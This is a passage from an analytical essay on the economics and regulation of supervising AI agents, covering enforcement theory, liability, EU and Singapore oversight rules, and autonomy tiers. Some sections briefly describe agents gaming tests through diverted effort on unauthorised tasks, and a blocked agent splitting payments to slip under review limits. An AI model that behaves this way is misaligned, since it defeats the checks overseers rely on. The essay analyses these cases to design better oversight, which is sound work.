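A record covers only the version of the agent that produced it. Employees change slowly, but a vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight without changing the agent's name or permissions. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns in connection with Utah that vendors may make significant changes to a tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

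Doctronic plans changes that make this warning relevant. The agreement provides for regular updates to the system's clinical guidelines and for training on clinical outcomes, but the review phases are based on patient counts and don't require the system to return to an earlier phase after an update. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had referred too cautiously. These are the borderline cases, which are absent from the existing record of approvals. The company also hopes to add new drugs, possibly including injectable ones. Utah's per-group rule would cover a new group of drugs, but not a new approval threshold for the old ones. The state's slides list regular assessment of model drift only as one of several long-term ideas.

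Restarting the count after every change would be the safest rule, but it could prevent an agent from ever earning autonomy. If the studio's agent makes 300 payments a month and needs a record of 3,000, a monthly update would keep it under review forever. The studio could refuse updates, but then it would miss the fixes they contain.

A more workable rule is to restart the record according to how much the update could change p. A new underlying model, a looser threshold for acting without a person, or access to new tools can change the harm rate of almost any action, so the record should restart for every action they affect. A corrected supplier address shouldn't restart any of it. For updates between these extremes, the deployer can run the new version on logged cases without letting it act, and have people review only the decisions that differ. If the new version decides 2% of 3,000 old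 payments differently, people review 60 payments instead of 3,000. Doctronic has to log every decision point, so Utah could ask for this test. The test works less well for agents whose early steps change what they see later, because the log contains only the path that the old version took. It also can't show how the new version handles situations that the old one never encountered, so the deployer should randomly check a larger share of actions for a while after any such update.

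Performance can also slip without an update, as suppliers, patients and the software around an agent change. Azevedo estimates how long a system can run before someone needs to step in by dividing how far its quality exceeds the required level by the rate at which quality falls. If a system is right 97% of the time, the deployer needs 95%, and performance drops by half a percentage point a month, the margin lasts four months on average. Nobody knows the rate of decline in advance, and a deployer can't measure it without continuing to check.

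## Which agent conduct to regulate when enforcement is costly

So far, the deployer has decided what to supervise by comparing the cost of a check with losses that fall mostly on the deployer. But agents also harm other people. If the design studio's agent emails one client's bank details to another, the first client suffers most of the harm, and the law may be the studio's main reason to prevent it. Enforcing the law also costs money, for inspections and court cases, so the state has to decide which conduct is worth regulating and how hard to look for violations.

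### Why full compliance is rarely worth its cost

Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970) describes the goal of enforcement as the degree of compliance that society "believes it can afford". With enough police officers, the state could identify almost every speeding car, but Stigler thinks spending on that scale makes sense only for crimes of enormous importance. Offenders respond to the expected punishment, which is roughly the punishment times the probability of receiving it. A $1,000 fine that one offender in ten pays deters about as well as a $100 fine that every offender pays.

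*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) sets out the standard model, in which a person commits a harmful act if the gain from it exceeds the expected fine. If the state catches every offender, the best fine equals the harm, because people then commit the act only when they gain more than others lose. If it catches only some offenders, the fine has to equal the harm divided by the probability of detection (Polinsky and Shavell, *law, public enforcement of*, 2008). An act that does $1,000 of harm and has a one in five chance of detection should therefore carry a $5,000 fine.

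The gain can be stolen property or the money someone saves by skipping a precaution, such as the cost of taking waste to a disposal site. For a deployer, it is usually the staff time saved by leaving an agent unsupervised.

Suppose 1,000 deployers each run an agent that will do $1,000 of harm to outsiders this year unless the deployer supervises it. The cost of supervision varies evenly across deployers, from almost nothing to almost $1,000. The fine for not supervising is $5,000, the most these deployers can pay. An inspection costs the regulator $500 and always reveals whether a deployer has complied.

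If the regulator inspects 20% of deployers, the expected fine is $1,000 and everyone complies. But the last few inspections aren't worth their cost. Raising the expected fine by $1 takes 0.2 more inspections, which cost $100, and persuades one more deployer to comply. Once the expected fine reaches $900, the next deployer would spend $900 on supervision to prevent $1,000 of harm, so society would gain only $100, which is no more than the extra inspections cost. The regulator should therefore inspect 18% of deployers and accept that 10% of all deployers will break the rule.

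| Cost of an inspection | Best share to inspect | Deployers who break the rule | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 19.8% | 1% | $9,950 |
| $500 | 18% | 10% | $95,000 |
| $2,500 | 10% | 50% | $375,000 |
| $5,000 or more | 0% | 100% | $500,000 |

The total is the cost of inspections plus the remaining harm, minus what rule-breakers save on supervision. At $500 an inspection, full compliance would cost $100,000, only slightly more than the best policy. At $2,500 an inspection, it would cost $500,000, as much as having no enforcement.

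Larger fines can replace some inspections. If these deployers could pay $10,000, the regulator would need to inspect only 9.5% of them at $500 each, and the total would fall to $48,750. But a fine can't exceed what the offender owns, which limits how far the regulator can cut inspections. Stigler adds that severe punishments for small offences remove the reason not to commit large ones. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Enforcement also punishes some innocent people, and their losses grow with the fine.

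Stigler doubted that society should count an offender's gain as a benefit, since nobody values what a murderer gains from murder. A deployer's gain is different because the staff time it saves can go to other work. If the regulator ignored those savings, full compliance would be the best policy in this example at any inspection cost below $5,000.

He was also concerned that enforcement agencies ignore the costs they impose on the businesses they regulate. If each inspection also takes $200 of the deployer's staff time, its total cost is $700, and the regulator should inspect 17.2% of deployers instead of 18%. Agencies also tend to report activity instead of results. In fiscal 1966, the US Federal Trade Commission spent $1,272,000 plus overhead policing fur and textile labelling. It inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases. That is about $100 per plant or $6,000 per case, but neither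 figure shows whether the work prevented enough mislabelling to be worth the money. An AI regulator that reported how many agent logs it had audited would have the same problem.

Automation will probably change some enforcement costs more than others. In *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (1990), Polinsky and Shavell distinguish fixed costs from variable ones that rise with the number of offenders, and show that the best fine reflects the variable costs. Suppose each violation does $1,000 of harm, the regulator catches and prosecutes one in five offenders, and each prosecution costs $200. The expected prosecution cost is then $40 per violation, so the fine should be $1,040 divided by 20%, or $5,200. The cost of building a program to scan agents' logs is mostly fixed, so it would not directly affect the fine.

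### Why some minor acts should stay legal

The example has only one offence, but a deployer can be slightly careless or very careless. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, study offenders who choose how harmful an act to commit. In their model, the state monitors all acts at the same rate but can punish them differently. They find that for minor acts, expected penalties should rise more slowly than the harm, and that a range of very minor acts should be legal.

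The state can have reason to leave minor acts unpunished, even though they do some harm and it is already monitoring them. *Marginal Deterrence at Work* (Crino, Immordino and Piccolo, 2017) summarises the reasoning. To push someone towards a milder act, the state has to raise the expected penalty on every more serious act, but there is a maximum it can't exceed. Penalising minor acts leaves less room below that maximum for gaps between penalties.

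Suppose a regulator inspects 10% of deployers and can fine them up to $10,000, so the expected fine is at most $1,000. It charges the full $10,000 for leaving serious actions unsupervised. It is considering a $1,000 fine, or $100 in expectation, for leaving only minor actions unsupervised.

| What the deployer leaves unsupervised | Supervision cost saved | Harm to others | Net gain if minor lapses are illegal | Net gain if minor lapses are legal |
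|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Minor actions only | $150 | $100 | $50 | $150 |
| Minor and serious actions | $1,100 | $2,000 | $100 | $100 |

A deployer who faces both fines does best by supervising nothing, which causes $2,000 of harm. If the regulator drops the fine for minor lapses, the deployer does best by supervising the serious actions, and the harm falls to $100. The fine for minor lapses reduces the extra penalty for serious carelessness from $1,000 to $900, which is less than the additional $950 the deployer saves by being seriously careless. This happens even though the expected fine for minor lapses equals the harm they cause. The regulator could instead keep both fines and inspect about 10.6% of deployers, but the extra inspections would cost money.

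Mookherjee and Png also find that, for more harmful acts, the balance between the costs of monitoring and punishment determines whether expected penalties should rise faster or more slowly than the harm. Crino and colleagues report that the state should raise the expected penalty on every illegal act when monitoring gets cheaper and lower it when monitoring gets more expensive. This result doesn't show whether cheaper monitoring should widen or narrow the range of legal acts.

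Some evidence suggests that governments behave as the model predicts. Crino and colleagues compared the sentences of 7,963 inmates of American prisons, using police wages as a measure of monitoring costs. A 10% rise in police wages was associated with 3–6% shorter sentences. They controlled for differences between states and for trends within them, but they acknowledge that the theory offers little help in proving causation. Prison sentences are also very different from rules for software, so the finding is at most weak support for applying the model to AI agents.

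The case for legalising minor acts depends on monitoring everything at one rate, but a regulator can often monitor different acts separately. Shavell's *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* (1991) shows that the best penalties differ between these two cases. If all enforcement is general, like a police patrol that can catch many types of offender, the best penalties are low for minor acts, rise with the harm, and reach the maximum only for the worst acts. If the state targets each kind of act separately, then under fairly broad assumptions the best penalties are extreme for all of them, because a large fine lets the state spend less on detection.

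With separate inspections, the scope of regulation also depends on the cost of an inspection. In the first example, the regulator had to spend $100 on inspections to persuade one more deployer to comply, so a lapse that does less than $100 of harm isn't worth inspecting for. At $50 an inspection, this cutoff falls to $10, and at $2,500 it rises to $500. Cheaper inspections therefore make it worthwhile to regulate less harmful conduct, just as cheaper checks make it worthwhile for a deployer to check less harmful actions.

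AI agents are likely to face both enforcement that detects many kinds of violation at once and enforcement that targets one kind. An inspector who audits an agent's log sees trivial actions along with serious ones, as an officer on patrol does. Banks can monitor the payments that pass through them without looking at anything else the agent does. A regulator could reasonably set penalties for payment violations without considering how it penalizes email violations, but it should be wary of punishing minor lapses that turn up in the same audit as major ones.

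### Penalties reach people, not software

In these models, the person who chooses the act also pays the penalty. With an AI agent, the deployer or the developer pays, so a fine can only change what they decide beforehand, such as which agent to use, what it is allowed to access and who checks its work. The argument for legalising minor acts therefore applies to AI agents only to the extent that deployers choose how careless to be, as they do in the example.

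The state also has to choose what the penalty depends on. Under strict liability, a deployer pays for any harm its agent does, while under fault-based liability it pays only if its precautions fell below some standard. Polinsky and Shavell show that if violators are certain to be caught and can pay, either rule can lead people to take the right precautions. But a fault-based rule requires the authority to know what prevention would have cost as well as how much harm occurred.

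To decide whether the studio was at fault for not checking a payment, a court would have to estimate the probability of a bad payment, how often a review would catch one, and the cost of false alarms. Most deployers don't know these numbers even for their own agents. Strict liability leaves the calculation to the deployer, who at least has the records, but a deployer who took every sensible precaution still has to pay when something goes wrong.

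The state can also set safety rules in advance instead of waiting for harm. In 1984, Steven Shavell compared such regulation with liability by four criteria. Liability works better when the people running an activity know more about its risks than a regulator does. It also tends to have lower administrative costs, since courts get involved only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when those responsible could not pay for all the harm they might do, or when they would often escape a lawsuit.

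Liability works well for the studio's ordinary mistakes because the studio knows its own suppliers and files better than any regulator could, and a client who receives the wrong report knows whom to blame. Polinsky and Shavell similarly argue for leaving contract disputes largely to private lawsuits because the victim knows who broke the contract.

People harmed by an AI agent may not know whose agent it was, or even that an agent was involved. Polinsky and Shavell argue for public enforcement when victims can't identify who harmed them. Rewarding private investigators instead could lead them to compete wastefully to find the same violators, and finding violators may require force, which states rarely want private parties to use. Agent identifiers would let more victims sue and would also help public inspectors.

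Liability also gives small companies with powerful agents too little reason to prevent harm. Suppose a startup has $2 million in assets and runs an agent with a 1% chance each year of doing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the startup can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $20,000 a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, however strict the liability. When the potential harm exceeds a company's assets like this, a rule that requires precautions makes more sense, provided the state can afford to enforce it.

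### When a deployer's best choice is bad for everyone else

A deployer can apply the break-even rule correctly and still supervise too little, because it has no financial reason to count harm it won't have to pay for. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of an error that would cost the studio $100 and other people $900. A $1 review that catches half of these errors would prevent $5 in losses on average, but the studio skips it because only 50 cents of those losses would be its own.

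Making the studio pay the $900 whenever the harm occurs would fix this. But if victims trace the harm to the studio only one time in ten, the studio expects to pay only $90 each time it occurs. The review then saves the studio 95 cents in expected payments, so the studio still skips it. The state would have to find more of the harm or charge the studio $9,000 each time the harm is traced to it.

Catalini and colleagues expect this problem to spread as automation gets cheaper and human verification does not. They divide work into four zones.

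| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

A payment to a known supplier belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone, because a program can make it and a bookkeeper can confirm it in seconds. Catalini and colleagues suggest that early AI products clustered around chat, images and short pieces of code for the same reason. The main problem is the Runaway Risk Zone, where an agent can produce work such as a year's financial plan at almost no cost, but an expert would need days to check it. Companies that deploy such work unverified keep the gains, while other people bear much of the risk. The other two zones create less of this problem because agents do little of the work there.

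Catalini and colleagues also argue that fewer people will be able to verify agents' work. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so automating junior jobs reduces the number of future experts. They cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Experts who record what they know also help train the systems that replace them. Companies have little reason to train reviewers whom their rivals could then hire, so the shortage is partly a problem for the state.

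The paper recommends liability rules that make companies bear the rare but very large losses their agents cause, along with standard incident reports and auditable records. The reports and records would also let insurers price an agent's risk. Using insurance this way is sensible because an insurer that has to pay for the harm has a reason to inspect, but it works only if victims can prove their losses and the policy covers them. The zones are also less fixed than they appear in the table, since a better tool for checking financial plans would move financial planning out of the Runaway Risk Zone.

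Even if a law makes the company pay, an employee usually decides how carefully to check the agent's work. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to give a task to an AI system and how much effort to spend checking the result. The employer judges the outcome but doesn't see how the worker reached it. In the paper's illustrative settings, the AI system succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer.

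If doing the task by hand costs the worker 2.5 units of effort, those settings give the following values.

| What the worker does | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegates, and is poor at checking | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates, and is good at checking | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Both kinds of worker prefer to delegate. The good checker finds about 58% of the AI system's errors and redoes those tasks, so the employer gains. The poor checker would find too few errors to justify the effort, so they don't check at all, and the employer loses. In this model, each worker is doing what is best given their own costs, and neither is lazy or overconfident.

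A worker's behaviour can also change abruptly. A worker who is poor at checking does everything by hand as long as manual work costs less than 1.4 units. Just above 1.4, the worker delegates everything and checks nothing, and the value to the employer drops from about 7.1 to 4.9. A better AI system can cause the same switch. If manual work costs 1 unit and the AI system's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the poor checker starts to delegate, and the value to the employer falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

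These numbers are invented, but they give regulators a reason not to rely on a good record from before a price cut or an upgrade. They also show why fining a company may not by itself improve supervision. The company has to change what its employees gain or lose from checking, and Huang and colleagues find that such changes can also help the institution up to a point and then hurt it, or hurt it at first and then help.

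Companies don't necessarily verify too little. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pinter (2026) models an economy in which every firm's agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without solving the problem. Each agent's objective includes both its firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task. As agents divert more capacity, a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output becomes more likely.

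In the model, market prices discourage some of this diversion. When agents do less useful work, firms need fewer people to work alongside them, so wages fall. Lower wages make useful AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to it. The threat of a common loss increases diversion, because it lowers the expected profit from useful work but not the agent's test score. For example, if the loss would destroy 40% of output and its probability rises from 5% to 25%, the share of profits that firms can expect to keep falls from 98% to 90%.

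Pinter then lets firms pay for verification that reduces their agents' incentive to divert. If all firms verify more and keep the same AI capacity, people are not necessarily better off, because the increase in useful work raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly undoes the effect of the verification. But if firms together shift a little spending from AI capacity to verification, people can be better off, because this reduces diversion and the risk of a common loss without reducing useful production. A rule requiring more verification might therefore achieve less than a regulator expects if firms keep expanding their AI capacity.

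The wage effect requires agents whose goals include the firm's profit, perhaps because its revenue pays for their computing. It's hard to see why a coding agent that cheats on tests today would cheat less because engineers' wages had fallen. Pinter also chose the model's parameter values by asking language models for plausible figures. Their central answers imply little diversion for now, but that result is not evidence about real agents. The paper is more useful as a warning that what helps one firm may not help when every firm does it. For instance, a small charge on AI capacity raises welfare in one sector of his numerical example and lowers it in another.

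### Rules that wait for cheap compliance

If AI makes it cheaper to comply with regulation, a legislature could pass a rule now that takes effect once compliance is cheap enough. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, call this an automatability trigger. The two generally disagree with each other about how strictly to regulate AI, and they present the trigger as a way to ease the conflict between regulating too early and too late.

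Complying with regulations can be expensive. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a California state estimate that initial compliance with its consumer privacy law would cost about $55 billion, and a study that found the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. They expect AI agents to take over much of this work, including safety tests, incident monitoring and reports to regulators. Technology has made compliance cheaper before. Complying with the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan turned out to be much cheaper than first estimated, largely because the price of renewable energy fell.

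The sample bill would fine anyone who exports the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of certain AI models without permission. It covers models that used more than $10 million of computing in training and would substantially help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. "Substantially" means raising the person's chance of success by 50% or halving the cost, compared with having only the internet. Experts currently have to do much of the testing for such help by hand, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one.

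The bill would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated test exists with these features:

- it can tell whether a model is covered, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1%
- it is available to every regulated firm on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model
- it produces a clear summary that a person can review

All the numbers are placeholders. Existing laws often limit costs by covering only models trained with a lot of computing power, so the burden falls on companies that can afford it. A trigger would cap the cost for every company. It would also give software developers reason to expect a market for compliance tools.

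Suppose companies test 1,000 models and 5 are dangerous. A test with 1% error rates would flag about 15 models, 10 of them harmless, and testing would cost up to $10 million. At $200,000 per expert evaluation (an invented figure), evaluating the 15 flagged models would add $3 million, while evaluating all 1,000 would cost $200 million. As with Claude Code's classifier, everything gets the cheap check and people review very little.

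The trigger may bring the rule into force too late. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous capabilities may appear before the tools that make compliance cheap. The trigger depends only on the cost and quality of compliance, whereas the break-even rule also depends on the harm. If an untested model carries an expected loss of $1 million, a $500,000 evaluation that catches 90% of the danger is worthwhile, but the trigger would delay requiring it until its price fell to $10,000.

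The companies the rule would cover might also prefer that nobody builds the tool. Outside vendors would want to sell it, but AI developers have the best access to their own models, and they don't have to comply until an adequate test exists. A legislature could deal with both problems by having the rule take effect when the tool is ready or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. The deadline would limit how long companies could benefit from delay, but compliance would no longer be guaranteed to be cheap.

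The accuracy requirement may be the hardest to satisfy. To show with 95% confidence that a test misses at most 1% of dangerous models, the government would have to run it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and catch every one. Probably no one has 300 such models, and building them would create the danger the bill is meant to prevent. The Secretary would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as partial tests or models with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous knowledge. O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that someone could misuse an automated test of this kind to train a model to be good at engineering pathogens.

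A rule could include a trigger, so that it takes effect only once AI tools have cut the cost of compliance enough. Policymakers would find it difficult to define and measure how much a tool saves, and harder still to predict what regulated companies would save in practice. Automation also won't remove some costs. AI agents can't guard a data centre, some safety tests need people to probe a model for weaknesses, and no software can shorten a mandatory six-month wait before a company releases a model's weights. A trigger suits a rule that mostly requires testing and reporting, but it could indefinitely postpone requirements whose costs tools can't cut.

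O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest treating companies that properly use an approved compliance tool more leniently, for example by inspecting them less often. This would save money if the tool prevents most violations, because inspections would then find fewer of them. But inspections also give companies a reason to use the tool honestly. In the example with 1,000 deployers, inspecting 9% of them instead of 18% would halve the expected fine from $900 to $450. A deployer who could save $600 by giving the tool misleading records would then gain by doing so. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny lenient treatment to companies that do this, but the regulator has to catch them first. To inspect tool users less often without encouraging misleading records, the regulator would have to raise the fine for submitting them, or the tool would have to be able to detect them.

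## Tiered oversight rules

A deployer can estimate a break-even point for its own agent's actions, but a rule-maker can't do this for every deployer, because it doesn't know how likely each action is to be wrong, what the error would cost, or how good the reviewer is. Most rules therefore sort actions or systems into a few classes and set the supervision for each class, an approach called tiered oversight. Deployers can then tell in advance what the rule requires. It is also much easier for an inspector to check whether a payment was above a limit than whether it was worth reviewing.

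Some cases will land in the wrong class. Suppose a $1 review catches half of the design studio's wrong payments, so it breaks even when a payment's expected loss is $2. If 1% of payments are wrong, a single limit should require review above $200. But suppose only 0.1% of payments to known suppliers are wrong, and 5% of payments to new ones.

| Payment | Expected loss | Under a $200 limit | Result |
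|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to a known supplier | $1.00 | Reviewed | Wastes $0.50 |
| $150 to a new supplier | $7.50 | Not reviewed | Loses $2.75 that a review would have saved |

Separate limits of $2,000 for known suppliers and $40 for new ones would correct both mistakes. If the studio makes 20 payments of each kind a month, the extra class saves it $65. But somebody then has to maintain the list of known suppliers and decide whether a supplier with new bank details still belongs on it. Each additional class creates more of this work and usually corrects fewer mistakes than the one before.

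A limit also gives people a reason to split a $300 payment into two of $150. An agent might do the same without meaning to evade anything, because a blocked agent often looks for another way to finish its task.

How often a rule misjudges cases, and in which direction, depends on what it uses to sort them.

| What sorts the cases | Why it is convenient | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Field of use, such as recruitment | The seller usually knows it before the sale | Treats all of a system's actions alike |
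| Type of action, such as payments | Software can read it from the command | Treats a $5 payment like a $5,000 one |
| Reversibility | Often clear in advance | Counts an action as reversible when repair is only partial |
| Money at stake | Already a number | Misses harm that has no price |
| Measured error | Uses evidence instead of a guess | Counts only the errors that somebody noticed |

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

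The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by field of use. Its human oversight rule, Article 14, covers only "high-risk" systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) divides these into two groups. The first consists of products that certain EU safety laws already cover, and AI systems that serve as safety components in such products. The second consists of systems intended for eight listed areas, including education, employment, law enforcement, migration and the justice system.

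The current text of the law, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a system's provider (roughly, the company that develops and sells it) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it misbehaves
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
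- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, they must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The law gives no formula for this and doesn't require a person to approve each action, so a provider could choose prior approval for a system that rejects job applicants and live monitoring for one that controls a machine. The experiments on human approval give reason to doubt that people can do what the article calls for.

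Article 14 is much more specific about systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers this rule disproportionate. If each person independently catches half of the wrong identifications, two people catch 75%. The second review costs as much as the first but stops half as many errors, so the expected loss must be twice as large to make it worthwhile. The second review is easy to justify when a wrong identification could lead to someone's arrest.

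None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed areas, but in June the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to postpone them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for systems in the listed areas and August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products.

### Classifying an agent that does many things

A law that classifies whole systems works better for a program that only ranks job applicants than for an agent that also books meeting rooms and orders paper. The agent has a single legal class even though its risk changes from one action to the next. The words "commensurate" and "proportionate" in Article 14 leave room to require more oversight of the ranking than of the paper order. A provider could also put the ranking in a separate product, so that only that product is high-risk.

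The opposite mistake, failing to require oversight of a costly action, is harder to fix. Deleting the studio's database could cost $50,000, but Article 14 wouldn't apply because design work isn't one of the listed areas. The article also aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which the studio's loss would hardly affect.

A general-purpose agent's risk class depends on what its provider intends it for, so a provider might try to avoid the rules by never mentioning high-risk uses such as recruitment. Gardhouse and colleagues discuss draft guidelines from May 2026 in which the European Commission tries to prevent this. A general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer wouldn't be enough if the same materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

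If the final guidelines keep this approach, many office agents could be high-risk by default, even when they do routine tasks such as ordering paper. Providers would have a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses clearly. A deployer who then turned such an agent into a recruitment tool would take on the provider's legal duties. The original provider would normally have to help the deployer comply, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses.

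Gardhouse and colleagues think Article 14 suits agents badly even where it applies. An automatic emergency shutdown works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it, and reversing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to. An agent that sends emails in situations nobody planned for may have neither. The criticism is fair for the stop button, but less so for the article as a whole, since a provider can choose to require approval before irreversible actions.

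Their criticism of how the Act divides the duties seems stronger. Providers must design for oversight, but deployers, who are closest to what the agent does, have fairly light duties. They must assign competent people, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend it if certain risks appear. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the general duty to follow instructions doesn't clearly oblige a deployer to set up a complex oversight process. A court might interpret that duty more broadly, but until one does, a deployer could plausibly claim that careful prior approval was optional even if the provider had specified it.

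### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore's approach is closer to the break-even rule because it considers individual actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The latest version, published in May and updated in June, incorporates comments from more than 60 companies.

IMDA treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact, much like p and L. Impact depends on the field of use, whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can undo the changes. Likelihood depends on how much the agent decides for itself, how complex the task is, and whether the agent is exposed to untrusted outside material. The framework suggests four kinds of checkpoint where a person should approve an action:

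- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical decision
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions that the user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

Software has to watch every action to find the unusual ones. This cheaper automated check can then send a person actions that a fixed list would have missed.

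The framework leaves much to the deployer, including how closely to supervise payments. Payments are on the list of irreversible actions, but IMDA also describes four levels of human involvement. A person approves every action at the first level, every payment at the second, and only payments above a set amount at the third. At the fourth, nobody approves payments in advance, though someone may audit them later.

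The framework also recommends checking the reviewers. Deployers should track how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Few rejections and fast answers may mean that people have stopped reading or that the agent has improved, and planting errors can help deployers tell which. If no reviewer is reachable, IMDA suggests denying the action by default. Denial is sensible for a payment, but less so when a delay is itself harmful.

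### Three tiers at an IT help desk

One of the framework's case studies shows how a company can turn these principles into classes. Dayos, a business software company based in Singapore, uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. Before launching the agent, Dayos scored each type of request by how severe an error would be, whether anyone could undo the error, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

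| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The user confirms the proposed fix, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Corrections to accounting categories, failed connections | The agent diagnoses the problem, and an engineer approves the fix |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, permission changes, new releases | The agent does not act |

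The third scoring question adds review cost to the classification, which most official schemes don't do. For every 1,000 requests, engineers approve about 300 fixes and handle 100 requests themselves.

Dayos considers everything in the first tier fully reversible, which is doubtful. It can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but someone may already have read the files. Impostors often ask help desks for password resets, and an impostor would confirm the agent's proposed fix. An audit two weeks later might find the mistake long after the damage was done. Access requests also closely resemble the permission changes in the third tier, so a small difference in wording could move a request from the loosest supervision to a complete ban.

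Tencent, another company in the framework, uses similar tiers in its coding agent, which can read files freely but needs permission to edit them or run commands.

Singapore also hosted an international meeting in May 2026 that produced a consensus on AI safety research, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. One of ten accompanying principles for managing agents is that human oversight should depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Under this principle, deployers can relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable, and developers should base such decisions on performance data instead of setting an agent's autonomy only once.

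The principle doesn't specify how much reliability is enough. At $1 a review, the studio needed 15 clean reviews for file edits but 150,000 for deletions. A deployer could cite the principle to relax approval for the whole agent after a few hundred good actions and still be making a serious mistake.

### Rules on decisions about people

In May 2026, cyber security agencies from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint advice on adopting agents carefully. The same month, China's internet regulator issued an opinion on standardising the use of agents. A Chinese standards committee also calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for highly autonomous operations. But the clearest binding rules on what an agent may decide come from privacy and data protection laws, most of which don't mention agents.

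These laws sort decisions by their effect on a person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the denial of a loan. It already applies, but the high-risk duties in the AI Act do not yet. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more of these decisions but gives people the right to learn about them, contest them and have a human intervene. China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people refuse a company's fully automated decisions if those decisions have a major effect on them.

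California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 for software that fully or largely replaces human judgement in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. Businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply. Under the rules, a human reviewer counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the software's output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

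The California definition matters because companies can escape rules like these by adding a person to the decision. A bank whose agent refuses loans might pay someone to click "confirm" on each refusal, which could cost less than complying with the law. Regulators then have to distinguish real reviewers from nominal ones, which they can't do from a record of confirmations alone.

A right to contest decisions is a form of after-the-fact review that takes little staff time. If an agent decides 10,000 loan applications and 3% of the applicants object, people review 300 cases, which probably contain an unusually large share of the errors. But nobody objects to receiving a loan that the agent should have refused. Applicants who don't know that an agent made the decision may not object either, so the duty to inform them is important.

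### Five roles for the user

Rule-makers could also classify agents by how much the user takes part in their work. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang propose this in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which names five levels of autonomy after the user's role. They illustrate the levels with an agent whose user wants a report on the economic effects of generative AI. The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level.

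| Level | User's role | What the user does | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs all the work | Searches the web while the agent suggests queries |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over at any time | Analyses data while the agent summarises articles |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences | Tells the agent which research to explore further |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves problems and approves important actions | Supplies a password and confirms the report's format |
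| 5 | Observer | Watches, with only an emergency off-switch | Receives the finished report |

The difference between levels 3 and 4 is subtle. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from a report, while a level 4 agent chooses a format and asks the user to confirm it. Confirming takes less of the user's time, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it is also easier to do without thinking.

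They propose that independent organisations issue autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The issuer could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. A developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that it stays at or below the level claimed. The issuer would also run its own tests. A new tool or environment would require a renewal, though minor changes could go through a faster process.

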